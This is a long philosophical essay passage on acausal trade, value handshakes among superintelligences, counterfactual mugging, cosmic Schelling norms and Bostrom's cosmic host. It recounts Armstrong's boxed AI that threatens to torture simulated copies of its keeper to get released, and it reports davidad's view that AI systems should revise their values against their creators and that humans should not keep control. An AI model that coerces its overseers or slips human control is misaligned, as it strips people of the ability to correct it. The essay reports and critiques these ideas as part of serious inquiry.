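Alexander introduces this kind of trade with two people in separate rooms who are about to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each has a computer that perfectly simulates the other's brain. One can propose a deal by thinking of it, since the other will see the thought in the simulation, and each can check whether the other means to keep the deal. A reader called bean pointed out that some information must have left the rooms earlier, when somebody copied the brains. Nobody can copy a brain in another universe, so a superintelligence would have to work out from first principles which universes there are, what lives in them and what those creatures eventually build.

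A reader called jonm doubted that two superintelligences could simulate each other. To put his point in numbers, suppose that a computer can use at most half the computing capacity of its universe, and that simulating a universe in full takes as much capacity as that universe has. For an AI in universe A to simulate universe B, A needs at least twice B's capacity. For an AI in B to simulate A, B needs at least twice A's. So A would need at least four times its own capacity, which is impossible if that capacity is finite.

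The superintelligences could manage without a full simulation. Alexander supposes that they model only the simplest universes, which have the most weight. But a reader called sammy noted that an AI in a universe with complicated physics may be able to model simpler universes whose inhabitants can't model it in return. The AIs in the most complicated universes would then have no trading partners.

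They could also trade without modeling each partner individually. An exporter can estimate the demand for umbrellas in a foreign country without knowing any of the customers, and a superintelligence might likewise estimate what AIs in other universes tend to want and how they tend to decide. Unlike the exporter's customers, though, those AIs must also predict their partners. If a distant AI has only a general picture of its partners, one partner's decision affects the deal only to the extent that it is evidence of what similar AIs decide. The trade then depends on how similarly they reason, as the outcome did for Hofstadter's friends.

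Peter Gerdes raised a difficulty that more computing power would not remove. If one agent copies the other and the other does the opposite, their predictions of each other cannot both be accurate, as with Bill's and Rose's programs. A reader called youzicha replied that agents who search for proofs up to some limit, as the programs of Critch and colleagues do, always arrive at a definite action. This removes the paradox, but the agents still need to know a lot about each other's code.

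An agent might also cheat. LessWrong's page on *acausal trade* considers the objection that one party could back out at the last moment, and replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted this too. That reply works well between equals, but a reader called deciusbrutus imagined "superduperintelligences" that behave exactly like honest traders until the deal is done, cheat the ordinary superintelligences and deal fairly only with each other. Another reader answered that the victims' simulations would expose the plan, and beleester replied that a clever enough cheat could fool its victim into trusting an inaccurate simulation. The LessWrong page itself limits such trade to agents that can predict each other and are close enough in power for the weaker to offer something worth having, so a pact on those terms would leave out many minds.

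One reader thought that a 1982 theorem by the economist Bengt Holmström ruled out value handshakes altogether. Suppose two workers split the value of what they produce equally. Each gets only half of what his extra effort adds, so each does less than would be best for both. Holmström proved that no way of dividing a team's whole output avoids this kind of problem. But the theorem concerns workers whose effort nobody can observe. If superintelligences can predict each other accurately, they can tell who would shirk, so the objection is only as strong as the reasons to doubt that they can make such predictions.

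### Would every superintelligence join?

Even a perfect predictor might see no reason to join the pact. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would count any resources it used for foreign goals as a loss, because nothing it does can cause an AI in another universe to do the same in return. Rice argues that a superintelligence that noticed CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself into what people call "son-of-CDT", an agent that changes only in ways that have good effects. This agent takes one box if the predictor is going to read its new code, because that code will cause the prediction, but takes both if the predictor has already read the old code. It never trades with other universes, since rewriting itself has no effect on them. Universes ruled by such agents would be isolated, and the members of the pact, unable to influence them, would ignore them.

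Competition might not eliminate such agents. In the LessWrong discussion *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, one contributor argues that only civilisations that control their own design will be strong enough to take part, and that these will have solved the problem of coordinating. Another suspects that whichever decision theory evolution favours will not trade across universes. This seems reasonable, because competition within a universe rewards only what has effects there. Someone replies that we can care about a spaceship after it has crossed the edge of a black hole, even though it can no longer affect us. But being able to care about a place beyond our reach doesn't imply that we can bargain with anyone there.

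An agent also has to care about other universes to gain from what happens in them. One of Alexander's readers doubted that caring about them makes sense. Another compared him to someone who does not care about Australia, and the first replied that he has causal relationships with Australia. Whoever is right about people, an AI's goals could extend to other universes or only cover its own. If it wants paperclips only in its own universe, it gains nothing from the pact.

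Between these extremes are agents that care about other universes but prefer their own. A reader called bobzymandias imagined an AI built by aliens who eat their babies. It wants as much baby-eating as possible, especially in its own universe. Suppose it can devote 100 units of resources to baby-eating if it stays out of the pact. If it joins, the pact will devote 10 units to baby-eating at home and 110 elsewhere. An AI that values all units equally would get 120 from joining, so it joins. An AI that values units elsewhere half as much as those at home would get 10 + 55 = 65, so it stays out. It would join only if it valued units elsewhere at more than 90/110, or about 82 percent, of those at home.

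Such an AI might still form a smaller pact with others that did not mind baby-eating and wanted things it was happy to supply. A reader called meltedcheesefondue also expected several trading networks, of which we would belong to only one. Rice notes that two superintelligences might do a handshake only with each other. If there are several pacts, each could be an equilibrium, since an agent whose likely partners are all in one pact has little reason to switch to another on its own. So even if belonging to some pact is better than belonging to none, agents might not all join the same one.

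Rice also questions whether each universe will have a single ruler. If AIs develop gradually, as the researcher Paul Christiano has suggested, a universe may contain many competing AIs, none of which can commit the whole universe to a pact. An AI that spent some of its resources on foreign goals might also fall behind neighbours that spent everything on growth. The AIs could avoid this by making a local treaty and joining together, but the pact would then also depend on a great many ordinary bargains succeeding.

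### Counterfactual mugging

So far, nothing in the argument protects the weak. To add that protection, Alexander uses counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging*. In Alexander's version, God tells you that he decided yesterday to toss a coin today. If it came up heads, he would ask you for $5. If it came up tails, he would give you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would have paid the $5 on heads. His predictions are always right. The coin has come up heads, so he asks you for $5.

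If you pay now, you lose $5 and get nothing. But if you had chosen a policy before the toss, a policy of paying would have been worth

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50,

and a policy of refusing would have been worth nothing. Nesov's original figures were $100 and $10,000, which make paying worth $4,950 on average.

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. Paying cannot cause the coin to have landed tails, and since you know that it landed heads, paying is not evidence that you will get the million either. Updateless decision theory, a form of policy-level reasoning that Dai devised, recommends paying. If God made such offers regularly, even a causal theorist would pay to improve her chances next time. Alexander points out that if you were designing an AI that might face this problem, you would want it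 to pay, and he thinks a similar argument applies to what kind of person you should be.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* discusses where the one-half in the calculation comes from. The obvious answer is that heads and tails were equally likely before God tossed the coin. A person who pays is therefore using the probabilities from before the toss, even though she knows the result.

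A reader called Desertopa was unconvinced because some other being might just as well punish people for their willingness to pay. Suppose a second god gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would have refused the first. If you are equally likely to meet either, refusing is the better policy, since it earns $1,000,000 from the second god and paying earns only $499,997.50 from the first. The argument for paying asks you to set aside what you know about the coin. If you dismiss the second god because the first is standing in front of you and you have no evidence for the second, you need a reason to rely on what you know about which god exists but not on what you know about the coin.

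### From the mugging to a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules for a society are those people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in it they would have. Alexander thinks that counterfactual mugging comes close to reproducing this veil. He imagines a poor man telling a rich man that God decided which of them would be rich. Before God decided, the poor man resolved that if he became rich, he would give to the other man as long as he predicted that the other would have done the same for him. Now he asks the rich man for the money. Alexander admits that this skips some complications, such as whether the poor man can really predict anyone's thoughts, and whether he made his resolution before he knew he was poor.

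The two cases also differ in the possible gain. In the mugging, you risk $5 for a chance at $1 million. If the rich man gives away $100, he would have received only $100 had he been the poor one, so at even odds he gains no money on average. As with sparing another AI's creators, the policy benefits him only if each extra dollar matters less to him the more he has. A superintelligence that values every paperclip equally would therefore gain nothing from such a policy.

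Equal weights also make it harder to claim that joining is always better. Suppose a strong superintelligence controls 90 units and a weak one controls 10, and working together would increase the total from 100 to 120. If they divide this in proportion to what each brought, they get 108 and 12, and both are better off. If they divide it equally, each gets 60, and the strong one would have done better alone. The strong one has a reason to accept the equal division only if it already reasons from behind the veil.

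### What does the veil hide?

A superintelligence that wanted to reason in this way would still have to choose a starting position. Suppose the strong superintelligence has 90 units, the weak one has 10, and each values its holding at the square root of the number of units. One more unit is then worth about three times as much to the weak one. They consider a rule that whichever is strong gives one unit to whichever is weak. Let b be the probability, from the starting position, that the superintelligence that is now strong would have been weak. The rule benefits it only if 3b is more than 1 − b, so b must be above about 25 percent.

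If a coin toss decided which superintelligence was strong, b would be 50 percent and the rule would be a good one. But superintelligences don't get their power that way, and one may have developed in a universe rich in energy while the other developed in a universe with hardly any. Rice mentions a superintelligence that could never have been strong, perhaps because one of its goals is to leave resources unused. For such pairs, b is close to zero, and the strong one gains little or nothing by being generous.

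It may not even be clear what it would mean to swap the positions. In the comments on owencb's *Counterfactual trade* (2015), gjm considers a white slave owner in the United States in the early nineteenth century. Given how that society worked, he finds it hard to see how any possible world could be like that one except that the owner and the slave had changed places. Similarly, KoudSpel asked how a superintelligence could predict another's mind without also finding out how powerful it was. The veil has to hide their relative power but not their goals, although in practice anyone who worked out their goals would probably learn their relative power too.

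Tegmark's multiverse raises another difficulty. If universes are mathematical objects, then which superintelligence is stronger is a mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of pi, and was never undecided. The superintelligences could instead imagine not knowing which of them they are. But then the pact would mostly reflect the goals that are most common among superintelligences, allowing for the weights of their universes, and would give very little weight to rare goals.

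They would also have to decide whom to count. Rice points out that if every individual counts, beings that breed quickly will get a larger share of the multiverse, which gives everyone a reason to create them. If only the ruler of each universe counts, its other inhabitants have no say. Rice adds that people who reason from behind a veil have drawn competing conclusions from it. Dai concluded that one might care less about the lives we would lose by failing to settle the universe, while Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, used it to give more weight to views that focus on the long-term future.

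### Would the agent exist necessarily?

Alexander calls the merged agent logically necessary. Even if his reasoning is valid, it shows only that if all coherent universes exist and all their superintelligences join, there is a universal pact. The pact is necessary only if those conditions are necessary too, as with the club's 40 percent attendance.

Someone who accepts Tegmark's view can say that the multiverse meets this test. If existing is just being coherent, then it is no accident that every coherent universe exists. A single very large universe would not meet the test. Distant civilisations might still form a pact there, but only because the universe happened to be large enough and to contain the right sort of minds.

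The claim that every superintelligence joins is weaker, and Tegmark's view makes it less likely. On that view, every universe that can be described without contradiction exists, including any whose ruler refuses to join. A son-of-CDT agent and an agent that wants paperclips only in its own universe both seem coherent, so some superintelligences almost certainly refuse. Alexander's claim covers only the sane ones. If "sane" means willing to join, the claim is merely true by definition. If it means good at achieving one's goals, an AI that wants paperclips only in its own universe is sane and still has no reason to join.

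The best defence is that universes containing refusers may have little weight. Rice finds it plausible that many or most superintelligences will follow one dominant law, though not the law Alexander describes. This is much weaker than the claim that all of them will, and nobody has done the calculation that would support it. A defender could add that even a partial pact is necessary in Tegmark's multiverse, because everything coherent exists there, but the baby-eaters' pact is just as necessary if agents somewhere would form it.

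Angra Mainyu pointed out that the agent would not be all-powerful either. No member can affect another's universe, so no member can help the creatures that suffer in a universe that has not yet produced a superintelligence. Alexander himself says that the merged agent has no direct power in such universes.

### Rewards for mortals

Alexander nonetheless thinks the agent could help the people in them through what he calls simulation capture. He takes the idea from Stuart Armstrong, who imagined an AI that is locked in a box and wants its keeper to let it out. The AI says it is running a million conscious simulations of the keeper, all hearing the same words, and that it will torture them if it stays in the box. If this is true and the keeper cannot tell which one he is, he has only one chance in 1,000,001 of being the original. Christiano traced the idea to *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating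 Belief*, a 2004 paper by Adam Elga.

Members of the pact could also use the same method to help people. When someone dies, a member in another universe could simulate a thousand copies of them, starting from their last moment, and give the copies a pleasant afterlife. Alexander suggests that if two copies with the same experiences are one consciousness, most of the dying person would be in the simulation. People who foresaw this would have a reason to be good.

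A reader called Huzuruth rejected the idea that copies are the same person. If someone punched a billion copies of him, he wrote, he would never have a bloody lip. Rice adds that there may be no such thing as the same moment in two universes. The pact's members could start from the person's final state instead, but to find that state they would have to simulate the life that led to it. If the simulation were detailed enough to be conscious, they would have to repeat all the suffering in a person's life to reward that person.

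The promise of an afterlife has an advantage over Roko's basilisk because it offers a reward instead of making a threat. Christiano observed that we have reason to be people whom rewards can motivate, since such people get rewards, and reason not to be people whom threats can motivate. But anyone who wanted the reward would have to know what behaviour earns it, and Rice expects the pact's law to look mostly alien to us. If most civilisations make mistakes when they give their AIs goals, the pact will average those mistakes. A rival pact might also reward the opposite behaviour.

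A reader, Ben Thompson, wrote a dialogue in which a mortal asks the agent what it wants. It replies that his simulation of it is too crude to answer. The mortal then realises that he could build a superintelligence with humanity's own values and have it join the pact, so that the pact would reward people for what they already do, however cruel or stupid. When another reader wondered whether the agent might explain the odder rules of actual religions, Alexander replied that he could not think of any way for it to tell us what it wanted, so if we were right about what it wanted, that would have to be a coincidence.

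## Shared norms among minds that never meet

Several proposals related to Alexander's don't need the pact. If minds everywhere think about how minds like them should behave, they may settle on the same norms without making a deal, and someone on Earth could work out those norms by the same reasoning. Nobody here has observed a distant mind, so each proposal has to explain how we could learn which norms such minds would settle on.

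### One set of weights for everyone

Oesterheld applies superrationality to civilisations scattered across a very large universe. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and your world has hardly any left. You could reduce it slightly further, which you value at 1 unit, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to people elsewhere who care about such things. One of those people lives in a world with nearly all the art she could want but a great deal of suffering, which she could relieve while giving up little that she values. If each of you does what the other values, you both gain.

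Suppose her choice mirrors yours, so that she can do 100 units of good by your standard if she gives up 1 unit by hers. Let d be the amount by which your helping raises the probability that she helps. If you help, you give up 1 unit and expect to gain 100d, so helping is worthwhile if d is above 1 percent.

But your choice is also evidence about the choices of everyone else who shares your goal, and each of them who helps the art lovers gives up 1 unit of the relief you wanted. If there are A art lovers and S other people like you, and the same d applies to all of them, helping changes your expected total by 100dA − dS − 1. When both groups are very large, this is positive only if the art lovers number more than about a hundredth of the people like you. So whether you should help depends on how many art lovers there are, which nobody can count.

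Oesterheld argues that everyone who reasons in this way should maximise the same weighted sum of all their goals, with the weights chosen so that each of them gains the same amount. Even a moderate bias towards one's own goal can leave everyone much worse off. Suppose you and the art lover have 10 units of resources each. Each unit of your resources can produce 1 unit of relief or 2 of art, and each unit of hers can produce 2 of relief or 1 of art. If you weight relief at 0.7 and art at 0.3, a unit of your resources is worth 0.7 as relief and 0.6 as art, so you produce 10 units of relief. If she has the opposite bias, she produces 10 units of art. With equal weights, you would produce 20 units of art and she would produce 20 of relief.

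The fixed point is a shared set of weights. Each agent has reason to keep using these weights as long as its doing so is evidence that the others use them too. Many sets of weights meet this condition, and some would leave you or the art lover with nothing, just as a weight of 0.7 on paperclips would have left no thumbtacks. Requiring equal gains excludes those sets, but only once the parties have agreed on a scale for measuring gains.

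Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2023), which uses a later name for the idea, treats it as a bargaining problem between agents who are unsure what the others want. He argues against weighting agents' goals just by putting them on a common scale, and suggests that distant agents might all think of Nash's bargaining solution. In his examples, the gains shrink as an agent becomes less confident that its partner exists.

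In this kind of cooperation, the agents you help need not be able to help you. By the same reasoning, a third agent you cannot help becomes more likely to help you. But your partners must care about what happens in our part of the universe, and their decisions must be correlated with yours. Some critics think the second condition leaves few partners.

Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. He thinks that studying how evolution and culture shape values can give us at least weak evidence about what distant cooperators want. The theory behind these mild recommendations is more radical, because it implies that if there are countless cooperators, your own values should hardly affect what you do, except as a clue to what the others value.

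### Changing places in imagination

Counterfactual trade is a more modest version, between people whose situations we can easily picture. You help someone because you assume they would have helped you if you had changed places, as in Alexander's story of the rich man and the poor man. In effect, you treat others as you would like them to treat you. People can more easily picture changing places with a neighbour than with someone in a very different society, which might explain why they feel less obliged to those further away.

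If people traded with more and more of these imagined partners, their interests might converge on an average that no individual could noticeably shift. This would be a kind of shared morality, though the original proposal leaves open whether it counts as moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks.

The average might not be fair. If one party's goals are at 0 on a scale and another's are at 1, and each repeatedly moves a fifth of the way towards the other, they meet at 0.5. But if the first party is powerful and expects less from trade, it might move only a tenth of the way each time while the second moves three tenths, so they would meet at 0.25. Any position they share is a fixed point, and their relative willingness to move determines which one they reach. Beings that cannot trade would have no influence on the result unless some of the traders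 cared about them.

One sceptic asked how anybody can trade with a figment of their own imagination. A defender can answer that the imagined partners exist somewhere if the universe is large enough, or that acting as if they existed may be a simple rule that leads to better results among real people. The second answer is easier to believe, but the reason it gives for being good to one's neighbours has nothing to do with distant minds.

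### Norms found by argument

In many stories about acausal trade, one civilisation simulates another, which is simulating the first, and so on. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) thinks this is a poor model. Writing arguments or proofs about each other would take civilisations far less computing power. They would also do better to work out what distant civilisations generally value than to make deals one at a time. Critch thinks moral philosophy is the closest humans have come to doing this.

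On his account, a norm that most civilisations follow is an obvious one to agree on, and agreement brings it more followers. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people who cannot communicate choose because each expects the others to choose it. The feedback between agreement and adoption can, like the bank run, have two stable fixed points, one where everybody follows the norm and one where nobody does. This feedback magnifies whatever lead a norm already has, so something else has to explain why that norm was ahead.

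Critch's logical model is a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that every civilisation supports a certain norm, and let □ mean, as before, that there is a proof. Suppose we can prove that the civilisations have the following disposition: if there is a proof that □x → x, they all support the norm. In other words, they support it once they can show that a proof of their support would be correct. The lemma shows that they do support it:

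1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not it has a proof.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Since line 1 has a proof, any proof of x can be extended to a proof of □x → x.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the disposition we assumed.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Lines 1 to 4 are a proof of line 4, so line 4 has a proof.
6. x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

The reasoning refers to itself but still ends. However, the proof works for any norm, whether a ban on drawing logarithmic spirals or a ban on theft, as long as the civilisations have the right disposition towards it. The spiral example comes from a reviewer of *Acausal normalcy*, who suggests that most civilisations might hate the spirals for some unknown reason. The reviewer also doubts that proofs are the right model, because searching for them takes too long and the results are hard to extend beyond simple games.

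Critch expects many of the shared norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Most people think asking before entering someone's home matters more than keeping up with fashion, and he thinks this is because only the first norm protects a boundary. The same norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth or filling it with copies of themselves. Since living things need boundaries to exist, minds everywhere might see the point of respecting boundaries.

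This is plausible, but Critch leaves the detailed argument for later, and the reviewer has seen little mathematics to support it. Another critic suggests that people respect boundaries mainly because crossing them provokes damaging resistance, which might not deter an AI much more capable than we are. The reviewer adds that powerful agents have less to fear from others, and that it is unclear who counts as an "other". Humans might not be advanced enough to count, or we might already be seen as defectors whom anyone may exploit because of how we treat animals.

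Critch hopes that thinking about these norms will make people a little kinder and more respectful, and he wants them to have time to decide whether to accept the norms. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey these norms.

### A question put to everyone at once

In a later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch tries to make the distant norms easier to identify. Two people who have to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow, but can't communicate, would probably both go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Now suppose every kind of intelligent being is asked whether stealing is good or bad. They can't communicate either, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls the answer most would give the cosmic Schelling answer.

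Either answer, "good" or "bad", could be a fixed point. If everybody expected everybody else to say "good", they would all say it, and it would be the right answer. Critch thinks they would say "bad" because there is a short argument for it. Any civilisation needs fairly stable expectations about who controls what, and stealing, as he defines it, upsets those expectations. A civilisation that flourishes while openly approving of theft is much harder to imagine than one that flourishes while disapproving of it. Most respondents would notice this difference and expect others to notice it too.

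He adds that we can be more confident of the most common answer when the group is larger. Suppose each respondent independently has a 60 percent chance of leaning towards "bad". The probability that most of a group of 101 lean that way is then about 98 percent. But this assumes that we know which way respondents tend to lean. If we are only 70 percent sure that they tend towards "bad", and think there is a 30 percent chance that they tend equally strongly the other way, that probability falls to about 69 percent, and adding more respondents can never raise it above 70 percent.

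Critch describes a case in which a simple argument would mislead us. Suppose 10 percent of respondents say "good" for a simple reason, 20 percent say "bad" for a simple reason, and 70 percent say "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We would probably guess "bad", but "good" might well be the most common answer. He is confident about stealing partly because he has tried and failed to construct a complicated argument on the other side, but a civilisation with more computing power could consider arguments we cannot.

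The answer also depends on who is in the group. One reader found that when the question about Paris was in French, the suggested meeting place was the square in front of Notre-Dame. Critch's remedy starts with a distribution D, your estimate of how common each kind of mind is. You then ask what distributions the minds in D would propose, average them to get a new distribution D′, and repeat. If this process reaches a fixed point, your original guess might have less influence. However, there may be several fixed points, and you would have to predict what the first set of imagined aliens thinks about other aliens. Critch claims only more than 50 percent confidence that "stealing is bad" would remain the answer at each step.

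One reader questioned whether stealing would interest everyone. He often shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and gives their resources to others. A civilisation of agents that all share the same goal might do this constantly and never develop a concept of theft. Another reader pointed out that "Is stealing from outsiders good?" might get a different answer. Critch replied that groups belong to larger systems, which theft between groups would damage. This reply applies less well to civilisations that can never affect each other than to groups that interact.

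Critch suggests that following cosmic Schelling norms would make us easier to cooperate with, and so more attractive as partners, but he does not claim that beings who recognise such norms will act on them. When a reader said that the simplest answer to how to behave was to follow one's own all-things-considered morality, Critch said this sounded pretty reasonable. So he seems to ask only that we consider what these norms might be.

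### Coalitions that choose what to simulate

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, Vals (2026) interviews davidad, who directs an AI safety programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Distant minds have a more active role in his theory. He shares Tegmark's view that every consistent world exists, but thinks that some have more "reality-juice" than others. A way of living gains reality-juice when minds elsewhere choose to simulate it. They choose by a policy that they expect others to share, and that increases their own reality-juice in return. He claims that there is a largest coalition of such minds, and that the ways of living it likes to simulate and embody are the ethical ones.

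He compares this to link farms, groups of websites that linked to each other to rise in search rankings. Google's PageRank method scored a page partly by the scores of the pages that linked to it, so the scores were a fixed point. We can apply the same method to three worlds that each start with a third of all reality-juice. Each world's final share is half of its starting third, or 1/6, plus whatever it receives from worlds that simulate it. Each world passes on half of its final share, divided equally among the worlds it simulates.

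Suppose A and B simulate each other, C simulates both, and nobody simulates C. Then C has 1/6 and passes on 1/24 to each of the others. A and B have equal shares a, where

a = 1/6 + a/2 + 1/24,

so a = 5/12. There is only one fixed point once we know who simulates whom. But if B and C had simulated each other and A had simulated both, A would have been the one with 1/6.

davidad also says that there is "no bottom" to the structure. If this means that worlds have no starting shares, the fixed point may no longer be unique. Suppose four worlds form two pairs, and each world simulates only its partner and passes on everything it has. The first pair could then have 90 percent of the reality-juice and the second 10 percent, or the reverse, and either division would reproduce itself. The simulations would not determine which coalition was larger. One of Vals's readers called the theory a promissory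 note and asked how robust its definition of the largest coalition was. This example suggests that the definition needs more work.

Although davidad cannot observe the coalition, he infers four things about its policy. It must be fairly easy to work out, as Schelling points are. It must benefit everyone involved, because nobody can send an invasion force to another universe. It must welcome diversity, because a coalition gains reality-juice from more worlds if more kinds of mind can join. And it must use information from the worlds it simulates, or there would be no reason to simulate them. For example, an alien might discover entire forms of art in our world that it would never have thought of. The second inference is the weakest, because Older Brother's threat was also meant to work without an invasion.

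Oesterheld and davidad reach different conclusions from similar starting points, so if both are trying to find the point on which distant minds converge, at least one of them is wrong. Oesterheld wants every cooperator to maximise one weighted sum, while davidad rejects utilitarianism and regards optimising any single measure of the state of the world as essentially the root of all evil.

davidad's practical conclusions are also more radical than the others. He thinks it would be a mistake for recognisably human systems to keep control of most of the future. AI developers should give their systems values together with the means to revise them, even against their creators' opinions. He believes that current systems are close enough to the right values for further self-improvement to bring them closer, and he favours speeding it up, although he puts the risk at 5 to 8 percent and considers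 that unacceptable.

Vals is wary of acting on unusual metaphysics and asks whether people who do so tend to succeed. He knows of someone who he believes made a worse decision by reasoning about which observer they were likely to be. davidad answers that he has done all right, but he holds his views because they explain things that used to puzzle him, such as why anything exists. Vals points out that one success proves little, since clever people can often do well despite having strange theories.

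In an earlier conversation, *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), Gabriel Alfour disputes a different part of the view. davidad thinks goodness is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that many kinds of mind would form independently, and that recent language models have grasped it. He says talking to the models restored his confidence that it exists. Alfour considers such conversations poor evidence, because people adapt to whatever they spend time with and models amplify their users' tendencies. He also thinks hardly anyone can reason correctly more than a few steps away from what they can check.

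If morality were a natural concept, Alfour would expect people to have found standard solutions to some moral problems by now, as mathematicians have for many integrals. davidad replies that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. This is a fair answer to the objection that we should have found the concept already, but it does not explain how we would recognise it. Both agree that current models often deceive their users. davidad thinks this shows that the models do not yet act reliably on what they have understood.

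### The cosmic host

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) makes fewer assumptions about how distant minds would agree. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists because it could do so in several independent ways.

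Bostrom lists several ways the host might come to have norms. Its members might come to want the same things as they become wiser. They might develop rules by interacting, as people do, or by predicting one another, as in acausal trade. Even members in conflict might support a common norm, just as two countries at war might both want a powerful arbitrator to make them stop. Or perhaps nearly every civilisation loses control of its AI, and nearly all of those AIs end up with the same goal. Any of these processes could have a fixed point, but norms set by AIs that had escaped their makers' control would be very different from norms set by wise and kind beings. Bostrom does not say which process is most likely.

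He argues that we have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms, and should design any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, one that is cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's norms. We also should not insist on the voting system that seems fairest to us. The host might give one vote to each person, to each civilisation or to each joule of energy, or extra votes to those who arrived first. Under Oesterheld's proposal, by contrast, we would have to estimate the right weights ourselves.

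Bostrom tentatively infers that the host would want us to build superintelligence, because a well-designed one could find out what the host wanted and do it. If it concluded that the host would rather it did not exist, it could shut itself down. The host would probably care little about a delay itself, but it would care more if the delay made us less likely to ever build superintelligence. A leading developer that pauses for six months to check its safety measures will eventually feel pressure from competitors to continue, whereas a six-month worldwide ban might become permanent.

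These inferences depend on a superintelligence turning out the way the host would like. Bostrom says that the host might not welcome an antagonistic one, and that it is very unclear whether building a superintelligence sooner would make its character better or worse by the host's standards. So a host that cared most about the superintelligence's character might prefer a long delay. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable, and argues that it relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens expand, and whether such different minds would think alike.

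### How could anyone here find out?

Each proposal relies on a different source of information about the distant norms:

| Proposal | What we would reason from | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|
| Multiverse-wide cooperation | How evolution and culture shape values | Life on Earth may be unusual |
| Counterfactual trade | Changes of place that we can picture | We mostly picture people like ourselves |
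| Norms found by argument | What living things need, such as boundaries | Unknown conditions elsewhere |
| Cosmic Schelling answers | Short arguments that most minds could find | Longer arguments that we cannot follow |
| Simulation coalitions | What would make a world worth simulating | Our guesses about what simulators want |
| The cosmic host | Our own moral thinking | The peculiarities of human history |

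An essay on a "timeless value handshake" avoids the question by assuming that minds everywhere converge on what is valuable, but offers little support for that assumption.

All our evidence about norms comes from one planet. Suppose you think the share of civilisations that hold a certain norm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. You would then expect half of them to hold it. If you learn that ours does, Laplace's rule of succession raises that estimate to two thirds. Learning that a hundred independent civilisations all held the norm would raise it to about 99 percent. A hundred human cultures would tell you much less, because their members have similar bodies and common ancestors. AI models are not independent either, since they learn from human writing. If a model's answers about goodness match davidad's views, this may show only that he has understood the people whose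 writing it learned from.

Critch has the best answer to this problem, because he reasons from what any civilisation would need, so he doesn't have to assume ours is typical. But his method works best for norms against lying, killing and stealing, which nearly everyone on Earth already accepts. It would be more useful to learn about a norm we had never thought of, such as one against spirals, but we are unlikely to find one by looking for short arguments that are obvious to everyone. Advice about how fast to build superintelligence and how much control to give it would change our behaviour most, but it depends on much longer and less certain reasoning.

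Oesterheld and Bostrom both suggest leaving much of the work to wiser successors. A superintelligence could not observe other universes either, but it might be able to simulate the evolution of many alien societies and see which norms they developed. This would give it a much larger sample than we have. It would still have to decide which kinds of world to simulate and estimate how common each kind is.

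## Whether the arguments assume the moral conclusions they reach

Several of the arguments about distant minds end with claims about what is right, and critics suspect that these arguments assume moral claims from the start. Suppose a superintelligence simulated a million alien societies and found that nearly all of them ended up following one law. We would know what advanced minds agree on, and perhaps why, but we could still ask whether the law was good. In the same way, we can know that every shopkeeper on a street pays a gang and still ask whether the gang has a right to the money.

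### The charge of normative import

An argument involves normative import if it reaches a moral conclusion, none of its stated premises is moral, and the conclusion follows only with an unstated moral premise. For example, "Nearly every advanced civilisation would agree to ban theft, so theft is wrong" needs a bridge premise such as "whatever nearly every advanced civilisation would agree to ban is wrong". If the arguer leaves this premise out, readers may think that game theory has proved theft to be wrong. Stating it lets them ask why anyone should believe it, and whether it would still hold if the civilisations agreed to ban music.

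The missing premise may well be true. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, can openly combine this view with facts about what produces well-being. The objection is only to presenting a moral view as a discovery about rational agents.

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander is fairly candid about the premise that links his argument to morality. He writes that maximising total utility "is just the moral law, at least according to utilitarians", and adds that contractarians, who base morality on agreement, would probably accept this too. But in his conclusions he drops these qualifications, equates the merged agent with the moral law, and infers that its decisions will be just and decent. A reader who is neither a utilitarian nor a contractarian has no reason to accept that step.

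Alexander also changes whose utility the pact maximises. He first says it maximises the utility of all the entities "willing to join the pact". In the next paragraph, where he compares the pact with the moral law, he drops that condition and includes all the entities in the universe. A whale can't join a pact, but utilitarians care about its suffering. So the pact and utilitarianism cover different beings, and treating them as the same requires a judgement about who matters.

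The word "utility" also changes meaning. In decision theory, an agent's utility function only represents what it would choose. In utilitarian ethics, utility usually means how well someone's life goes. An AI that wants paperclips has a utility function even if it feels nothing and has no life that could go well or badly. Utilitarians who think that satisfying preferences is good in itself may find the step from one meaning to the other easier, but they would still have to decide whether an unconscious machine's preferences count.

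### Three civilisations and their weights

Imagine that three civilisations have to agree on one goal for a merged agent. The Hermit is a single mind that controls 80 percent of the resources. The Swarm has 1,000 minds and 15 percent of the resources, and the Council has nine minds and 5 percent. Here are three ways to weight them:

| | Hermit | Swarm | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| By power | 80% | 15% | 5% |
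| Per civilisation | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Per mind | 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.9% |

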